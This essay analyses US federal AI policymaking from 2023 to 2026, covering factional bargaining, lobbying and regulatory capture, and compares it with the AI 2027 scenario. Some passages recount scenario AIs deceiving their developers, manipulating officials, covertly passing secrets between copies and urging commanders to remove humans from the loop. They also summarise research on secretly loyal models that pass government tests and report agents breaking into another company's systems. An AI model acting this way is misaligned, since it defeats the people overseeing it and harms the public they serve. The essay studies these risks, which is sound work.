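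Only the committee's vote visibly changes the plot, and the other disagreements end within a few sentences. No official stalls an order he dislikes or goes to the President behind a colleague's back.

The AI Futures Project similarly writes about the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 as one agent. It explains in a footnote that the copies are "much more homogenous than any human organization", with far fewer internal factions. By that standard, the White House is less suited to being treated as one actor, but the project doesn't justify treating it that way in the scenario.

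The team's tabletop exercises may not have corrected this, because one player can represent a whole government.

### Reasons to simplify

A scenario is easier to follow if it treats the government as one actor instead of a dozen feuding officials, especially if it also has to cover two AI labs, China and a series of new models. The President's power over those officials is a better reason to do so. The Constitution gives executive power to the President, who can fire the cabinet. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that rivalry among officials explains less than it seems to, because the President picks most of them and decides whose advice to take.

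Crises can also unite people. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force with a single dissenting vote. In AI 2027, secrecy limits how many officials are involved, which leaves fewer people to form factions.

The 50 officials who know about Agent-2 come from five bodies, and none is from the Treasury. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). A writer who assumes that AI will be handled by the officials whose job titles suggest it may leave out the most important one.

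Treating the government as one actor becomes more realistic late in the race ending of AI 2027. By December 2027, cabinet officials and military leaders all consult Agent-5. Rival factions might still disagree, but they would be getting advice from the same AI.

### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison wrote the best-known critique of the unitary actor assumption. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), he explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, using a different model of government each time.

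The rational actor model treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves the country's aims. On this account, President Kennedy blockaded Cuba because a blockade put pressure on the Soviet Union with less risk of war than an air strike. Applied to AI, the model predicts that policy will depend on the facts about the technology and China, regardless of who holds office. AI 2027 mostly uses this model.

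Allison's organizational model treats a government as a collection of agencies with established routines. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognize them from the air. A forecaster using this model to predict AI policy would ask what each agency already knows how to do. The Commerce Department would probably write an export rule, the National Security Agency (NSA) would design a classified test, and the Pentagon would add a clause to its contracts. The forecaster would also expect each agency to protect its jurisdiction from the others.

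In the bargaining model, policy results from a contest among officials with different goals and amounts of influence. Their views often reflect their jobs. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers argued for days, and some who preferred other plans could accept a blockade because it left those plans available. Under this model, a decision about AI may depend on who attends the meeting and who speaks to the President last, and the result may be something nobody proposed at the start.

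### How the 2026 order came about

Readers can test the three models against the executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, because reporters covered the arguments behind it in unusual detail. Much of their information came from anonymous officials with a stake in the outcome.

Officials knew about Mythos in February, and by its limited release in April they were worried about critical infrastructure, according to Politico reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. The rational actor model fits this reaction well. The administration had spent a year dismantling President Biden's AI safety measures, and it changed course when an AI model became very good at finding security flaws. But the rational actor model doesn't easily explain why, that same spring, the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain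 risk while the White House was preparing guidance to help other agencies get around the exclusion, as Axios reported.

By early May, several agencies had their own plans for testing AI models. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House cyber office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The intelligence agencies also wanted to be in charge of testing. Each body offered a version of what it already did, as the organizational model predicts.

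Bargaining explains the next events better. Days after the Commerce Department publicized its agreements, staff at its testing center, CAISI, were told, without explanation, to take down the web page, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, suggested that models might go through a review "just like an FDA drug". Chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly played this down. Hassett then said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. Meanwhile, Bessent complained that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

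The officials eventually agreed on a draft that let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The draft assigned the NSA to set the threshold for which models counted, and gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found the Treasury's role odd because other agencies normally do that work, and suggested that Bessent's influence might explain it. If so, bargaining among officials overrode the agencies' usual division of work in the draft.

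| Official | Reported position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| David Sacks | Light regulation, so that America stays ahead of China |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael | Stricter controls than the draft contained |
| Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent | Early government access, with the companies' consent |
| Sean Cairncross | In the middle, looking for a text that protected the government and satisfied industry |
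| Vice President JD Vance's staff | No clear position, but opponents of the order urged them to raise concerns with Trump |

Hegseth's position would give his department more control over the technology, as would the position he had just taken in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use Claude. This fits the idea that officials' views reflect their jobs.

### The canceled signing

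Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, in front of leading technology executives. Sacks had seemed to accept the draft after a briefing from Cairncross and two other officials, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. He began to object late on Wednesday, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the White House staff. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on planes.

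Sacks argued that companies would feel they had to get government approval, whatever the text said, and that reviews could delay even small updates. He also feared that a later administration would abuse the system. Officials replied that minor updates were exempt and that a later administration could write its own rules anyway, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*.

Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump, but accounts differ on when. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) put their calls and Sacks's between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said Trump spoke to him only after deciding not to sign, and that he didn't know what was in the order. Meta said Zuckerberg's call also came afterward, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Sacks's call is therefore the best-supported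 explanation for Trump's decision not to sign, and the other two may have made no difference.

Many people had lobbied the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favored voluntary testing, though some companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. That same week, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the President signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also cited a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, in which 79% of Republican voters supported testing before release.

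Trump gave reporters a rational actor's explanation, that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. He was probably sincere, and one of Axios' sources said he simply "hates regulation". But neither Mythos nor China changed between Wednesday, when he planned to sign, and Thursday, when he refused, so his conversation with Sacks better explains the reversal. Sacks had left his White House post in March, so an organization chart would not have shown his influence.

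Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that the government had no reliable process for resolving disagreements about frontier AI, which left policy dependent on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". They thought it would be a mistake to blame the episode only on personal disorder, because a different President with the same weak process could have similar trouble.

### Twelve days later

After the cancellation, officials considered options ranging from keeping the 90-day review to dropping early access, according to Start Magazine's *How and why the White House is divided on AI*. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal, and aides worked on it through the weekend. They met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night, aides finished the text the next morning, and he signed it that day, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed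 the AI Executive Order*.

The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Companies that had asked for 14 days got about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted (60 of 76 days). This looks like the result of bargaining, since neither Sacks nor Hegseth got the policy he wanted. But Trump had also insisted on industry support, and executives at several large companies had warned him that he couldn't put off a decision forever. A single rational actor who wanted some protection against hacking at little cost to business might have chosen much the same policy.

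A forecaster who treated the government as one actor could therefore have predicted the result fairly well, though not the cancellation or the 12-day delay. The delay did little harm in 2026. But OpenBrain reaches a progress multiplier of 50x in September 2027, and at that rate a 12-day delay would equal 600 days of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The following week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), this effectively created a licensing regime, which the President had just declined to set up. The organizational model explains Lutnick's choice of tool, because the Commerce Department already runs export controls. The bargaining model better explains his rise, since he had reportedly been out of favor earlier.

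### February 2027 with three factions

The first major decision in AI 2027 can be rewritten as a dispute among factions. After the Agent-2 briefing, the President's technology advisers might want to impose stricter security terms on OpenBrain but otherwise leave it alone. Defense officials would want to require clearances immediately and put military staff inside the company. A middle group, led by the chief of staff, would want officials to test each new model for 30 days before OpenBrain uses it for research. The published scenario follows the course the technology advisers prefer.

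| Later event | If the technology advisers win | If the defense officials win | If the middle group wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Agent-2, February | Happens | Happens | Happens |
| Deadline for clearances | July | April | Probably July |
| First research use of Agent-3 | March | March | April |
| Warning about Agent-4, September | Stays inside OpenBrain | May reach the Pentagon | Probably reaches government testers |
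| Leak to the press, October | Happens | Less likely | Less likely |
| Chinese offer of a pause, November, in the race ending | The President refuses | The President probably refuses | The President may negotiate |

The theft happens in every version because Chinese spies are already inside OpenBrain and no faction could secure the company within days. Agent-4 is also misaligned in every version, since its goals come from how OpenBrain trains it. Thirty days of testing might expose the misalignment but wouldn't fix it.

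If the defense officials win, OpenBrain starts removing employees who sympathize with AI safety in February instead of May, and the future whistleblower may be one of them. If the middle group wins, worried researchers can take their evidence to government testers and have less reason to leak it to a newspaper. In either case, the public might not hear about Agent-4 in October, and something else would have to lead to the Oversight Committee.

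The Chinese offer is harder to judge. In 2026, Bessent wanted to explore a joint framework for advanced AI with China, but WIRED reported that the talks had to wait until the administration settled its own policy. An official like him in the middle group might persuade the President to consider a pause, or might still be arguing with the Pentagon when the offer arrived.

Supporters of the tests who win in February could lose later. With Agent-2, OpenBrain's research already runs at three times the normal pace, and Agent-3 raises this to four times. Delaying Agent-3 by a month therefore sets OpenBrain back by only one month of ordinary algorithmic progress. Agent-4 raises the pace from 25 to 50 times normal, so a month's delay in September sets it back by 25 months of ordinary progress. By then the technology advisers would have a much stronger case for ending the tests, and a single phone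 call to the President might be enough to end them.

### What a divided government costs the forecaster

A writer who splits the government into three factions has to guess what each one wants, how much influence it has and whether it will take part in the decision. The writer then makes nine guesses instead of one about what the President will do, and errors in those guesses compound.

Suppose the defense officials win only if a hawk runs the Pentagon (80%), he attends the meeting (70%) and the President sides with him (40%). The chance of all three is about 22%. If each estimate is 10 percentage points too high, the true chance is about 13%, and if each is 10 points too low, it is 36%. A direct guess of "about one in four" would have been no less accurate.

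The people involved also change quickly. When Axios described Lutnick's return to favor in June 2026, Sriram Krishnan, another influential AI adviser, and Cairncross's head of policy were both about to leave. The AI Futures Project published its scenario in April 2025 and could hardly have guessed that the Treasury would lead the response to a hacking model a year later. Even with hindsight, reporters can't establish whether Musk spoke to the President before or after the decision.

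Writers can limit the drawbacks of dividing the government by doing so only where it changes later events. In the February example, they could leave out the factions because the theft happens whichever one wins. The factions matter much more in the close October vote on Agent-4.

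## Company influence over the government

When officials disagree, a company only has to persuade the ones who will prevail. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the President's support for most of 2027 and gets nearly everything it wants until the October leak. OpenBrain's influence depends on what officials know, who advises the President, how much the country needs the company and, in the race ending, what its AI tells officials.

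### Four channels in AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, officials learn about OpenBrain's models mostly from OpenBrain. Late in 2025 the company assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. By August 2027 the President, who is used to people flattering and then betraying him, worries that AIs might do the same. He wonders whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. A month later OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the new model, Agent-4, is working against the company.

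OpenBrain may have believed what it said in August, but an honest mistake would mislead the President just as badly, because in the story he has no independent test to check the company's statements against. Officials have some influence over the company, which briefs them partly because they might find out anyway and be displeased.

In February 2027, the tech leaders who advise the President persuade him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". They could be right, since a takeover might drive away researchers. By November of the race ending, China has offered unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favor negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President directly, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

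The President sees OpenBrain as the country's best chance of beating China, so any limit on the company looks like help for China, even when weaker American labs ask for one in July. As a result, OpenBrain barely has to lobby. It depends on the White House for protection against spies and relief from red tape, but the White House also depends on OpenBrain because it has no comparable lab to turn to.

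In the race ending, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within months. Losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, and its copies on secure government servers have hidden ways to pass secrets to the other copies. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they agree to take humans out of the loop. OpenBrain no longer controls the model by then, so this influence benefits the AI rather than the company.

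An honest AI adviser might not make the President more cautious. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 presents a deal with China as one of three strategies, but the President chooses "We win, they lose" instead. The AI Futures Project took that phrase from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom it calls a billionaire lobbyist.

### What counts as capture

A public body is captured when it serves the interests of those it should control. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), call it capture only if policy consistently or repeatedly departs from the public interest and the industry brings this about on purpose. One favorable decision is therefore not enough, and neither is a policy that officials would have chosen without lobbying.

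A company can also get its way because it has a good argument or wants what the public wants. Decisions on which its interests conflict with the public's are therefore the most informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency has a 20% chance of being captured, and that a captured agency sides with the company 95% of the time. An independent agency does so 80% of the time when interests match, but only 30% of the time when they conflict. If the agency sides with the company when interests match, the chance of capture rises only to 23%. If it does so when they conflict, the chance rises to 44%:

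(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 44%

The public interest is hard to determine because people who disagree about AI will classify the same decision differently. Two other tests depend less on that judgment. Officials who were persuaded by good arguments should accept the same arguments from someone with no money, jobs or access to offer. They should also change course when independent evidence contradicts the company.

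Under these tests, the February decision in AI 2027 is weak evidence of capture, since many people with no stake in OpenBrain would also advise against nationalization. The November refusal is stronger evidence, because the President knows about the warnings over Agent-4 and still turns down an offer that the public wants him to explore. But he might have refused even without hearing from OpenBrain if he sincerely believed that America was about to win.

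### From influence to a seizure of power

Influence over a government could become control of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Like the AI Futures Project, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AIs loyal to a few people, openly or in secret, could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup. They also warn that a few people could have sole access to AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

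An AI model with a secret loyalty could reach the armed forces through ordinary procurement. Insiders at a lab would train the model to serve them, get it through the government's tests and sell it to the Pentagon, without needing to corrupt any officials. The government would be least likely to notice the loyalty if it relied on the lab's own test results.

Officials could also capture a lab. A President could use contracts, clearances or the threat of compulsion to get models that obeyed him personally, and then deploy them in the military and the police. He could present each step as normal oversight, and the lab's employees might be the only people able to refuse. Some protections against companies would make this easier. For example, a power to choose a lab's executives, which an honest government could use to control a reckless company, would also help a dishonest government control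 the models. Davidson and his coauthors therefore recommend safeguards that bind both companies and the government, such as checks for hidden loyalties.

The argument is weaker if several labs have similar models, because Congress, the courts or the military could use one lab's AI to check another's. It also assumes that governments will give AIs control of real force, which they could refuse to do. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a few people in OpenBrain's new leadership fantasize in November 2027 about taking over the world, but they hold back partly because their allies might lose their nerve or the AIs might betray them. Hidden loyalties would also be hard to conceal in models whose reasoning people can read.

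Some founders of real labs took the danger seriously long ago. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Elon Musk and Sam Altman in an email that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and he warned against a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Lobbying and staff movement

Companies' efforts to influence the real government are easier to measure than the results. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

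The frontier labs spend less on lobbying but are catching up. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Adding the third-quarter filings in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) brings their nine-month totals to $3.75 million and $5.64 million. Nvidia reported $6.04 million over the same period, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024. The companies use different accounting methods, so these comparisons are rough.

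Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, which Fortune (2026) described as one for every two members of Congress. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and White House officials to discuss export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

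People also move between the government and the industry. Sriram Krishnan came to the Trump White House from Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to labs. Many Biden officials went the other way, and a watchdog group keeps a list of them in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at the NSC.

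Job moves between AI companies and the government give officials expertise they badly need, but may also make them more lenient toward a possible future employer. Hiring former officials doesn't always help the company. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that Trump officials complained at a White House meeting about Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration. Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans, but this apparently didn't placate the Trump officials.

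### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and investors spent far more on the 2026 midterms than the labs spent on lobbying. Two rival groups did most of the AI-specific spending. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
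|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about $40 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary in the state even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

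The victory also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilized advocates of AI safety, and Brockman canceled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an Intercept analysis which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They cut back once they saw how the public felt about AI and datacenters.

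Donors also cannot count on the politicians they support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Musk, who runs xAI, spent over $445 million on the elections, far more than both AI groups combined, though his political aims go well beyond AI. About half of his spending supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

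Election results may still understate the influence of this spending. Opponents of a bill can stop it in either chamber or persuade the President to veto it, while supporters have to win at every stage. Leading the Future can therefore block bills with fewer allies in Congress than Public First needs to pass them.

### OpenAI's blueprint and what the government adopted

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed his order on frontier AI, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law. It asked Congress to turn the main requirements of state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into national rules. CAISI would test the most capable models before their public release but could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Because the plan is public, readers can compare what OpenAI asked for with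 what it got.

| OpenAI's proposal | Federal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory tests by CAISI before release | Voluntary tests, with a leading role for the NSA |
| No power for CAISI to block a release | No licensing system, but the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable |
| Yearly outside audits, required by law | A voluntary promise by six companies |
| Mandatory reports of serious incidents | Under discussion in the President's task force |
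| Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | Not passed |

OpenAI avoided a licensing system but didn't get the binding rules or the protection from state laws. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that Altman still praised the President's order and that his colleague Chris Lehane planned to lobby for CAISI to do the testing. The absence of licensing is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because David Sacks and others close to the President opposed licensing for their own reasons.

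The blueprint would place real burdens on OpenAI, including audits, whistleblower protections and liability for severe harm. But it also has a gap that would benefit a lab. Companies would have to report serious incidents involving "deployed models", which may not include models used only internally. A month after the blueprint, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and it isn't clear that the rule would have covered the breach. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses a similar ambiguity to avoid telling British officials about its internal models. OpenAI also proposed periodic outside assessments that would include powerful internal models, but these might come months after an incident.

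### Where companies have failed

AI companies often want different policies from the government. OpenAI wants federal law to override state safety laws, but in 2025 Anthropic lobbied Congress against a bill that would have blocked state regulation. In its blueprint, OpenAI calls for stronger export controls on chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales in China. An official who sides with one company on these questions disappoints another, so the outcome alone can't show that the industry as a whole has captured the government.

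Companies have also lost when many of them wanted the same thing, as with the failed moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* cited that failure as a sign of the industry's weakness. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and the Commerce Department's export controls took its newest models off the market, which would be unlikely if the company controlled the government.

Public opinion makes it riskier for politicians to side with the companies. In an exit poll that NDTV Profit cited, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. In AI 2027, the White House continues the AI race even though the public is just as hostile, with OpenBrain's net approval at −35% in July 2027.

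In that story, the President can more easily ignore voters because the next election is over a year away and he thinks only OpenBrain can beat China. In 2026 the government could turn to several labs with comparable models. If one of them pulled far ahead, officials would find it much harder to refuse its requests, even if it spent little on lobbying.

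## US federal policy from 2023 to 2026 compared with the scenarios

Congress passed only narrow AI laws between 2023 and 2026, so Presidents Biden and Trump made most federal AI policy, largely through executive orders. Presidents can quickly issue such orders and revoke those of their predecessors. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, but by June 2026 he was asking labs to let the government test their strongest models before release.

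### Biden's order and memorandum

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. Biden relied on a part of the Defense Production Act (DPA) that lets the government collect information from companies. This power is much milder than the DPA's priority and allocation powers, because a company only has to answer questions.

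The Commerce Department began to require reports in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Developers had probably trained few, if any, models above the threshold by then, so the reporting system got little use.

This rule would have changed the early part of AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain trains its 2025 model, Agent-0, with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. The rule covered training as well as release, so OpenBrain would also have had to report Agent-2, which it keeps for its own research. Officials might have misread the reports, and the order gave them no power to stop a training run, but they would have received information about internal models without depending on the company to volunteer it.

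In October 2024, Biden also issued a national security memorandum on AI. It gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release testing of at least two frontier models. By December, the institute had published results for one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The memorandum also required the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of how much models could help with hacking. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA met its deadline.

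### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump ended the reporting requirement on January 20, 2025, when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. He ordered a review of Biden's national security memoranda instead of revoking them all at once. Three days later he asked for a new AI plan, which the White House released that July. The plan treated winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

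Most of the Action Plan was about helping companies build faster, but it also directed CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also directed the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. With such agreements, the President in AI 2027 could get some of the computing power he wants by enforcing contracts, and would depend less on untested readings of the DPA.

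CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

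The government did a fair amount of testing despite having promised not to interfere with the industry. But Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* noted that officials did not name the models they had tested. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those models included the labs' most capable internal systems.

In December 2025, Trump signed the order against state AI laws. The Justice Department announced the task force it required on January 9, 2026, and later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In March, the White House released a legislative framework that would override state laws and create no new regulator. It remained a proposal, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The administration had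 done most of what it could without Congress, which would have to pass the national standard.

### The June 2026 order

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing system. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

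The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, but this overlooks CAISI's work. The larger change was to give the NSA the deciding role. Even this had a precedent, since Biden, who disagreed sharply with Trump about regulation, had asked the NSA for classified tests of how well models could hack 19 months earlier.

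Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On September 9, 28 groups asked the President to publish it. The signatories to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included Public Citizen, which usually favors regulation, and Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

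The order's 30 days are counted back from the date a developer shares a model with partners, but OpenBrain never shares Agent-2. A lab that did the same could comply with the order without showing the government anything, though the framework lets developers consult officials about models still in development. The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that automated AI research but was mediocre at hacking.

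### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, covers models during training as well as deployment, so on paper it reaches internal models that the June order can miss. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four things:

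- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its own board, which receives the reports

The outside auditor is the most useful of these if it can publish its findings or take them to the government, but under the accord it reports to the company's board committee. Trump called the deal "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but a company that breaks it faces no penalty. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

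The companies met administration officials on December 3 and committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would monitor models for unexpected access to other systems, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to say whether they have kept the accord.

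Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It would have as many members as AI 2027's Oversight Committee, but the accord gives no outside board comparable power.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on October 4, 2026, brings officials together without giving them new powers. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the President and his chief of staff. Under its charter, it is to propose ways to respond to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days it has to report began on October 4, its report is due on February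 1, 2027, the same month that OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Khaleej Times reported that Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. David Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang still advise the President on AI. AI 2027 was fairly accurate about the advisers, since its President also relies on people from the technology industry. It did not predict that an intelligence chief would coordinate the policy.

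The Justice Department announced its own counterpart on November 5. The group absorbed the January task force on state laws and may ask prosecutors to notify it before opening AI cases, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These changes could make the government act more like a single body, at least in court.

### Talks with China

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used it partly to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

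Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

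A hotline is of little use to a government that doesn't know an incident has happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. In early December, the United States still had no general federal requirement for companies to report such incidents. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

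President Trump's own position was unclear. Four days after the summit, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, Cybernews reported. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

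Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. It would also forbid American commanders from taking humans out of the loop, as they do in 2028 in AI 2027's race ending. But this is Bessent's description of a conversation, and neither country has explained how it could check that the other was complying. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

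### Scoring the scenarios by date

Few of the scenarios' government decisions can be scored by the simplest method, comparing each event with what happened on that date, because most are set in 2027 or later. The main text of AI 2027 mentions the American government only in passing in its account of the years before 2027. OpenBrain reassures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests, chip export controls hold China back, and in late 2026 the Defense Department "quietly but significantly" expands its contracts with OpenBrain.

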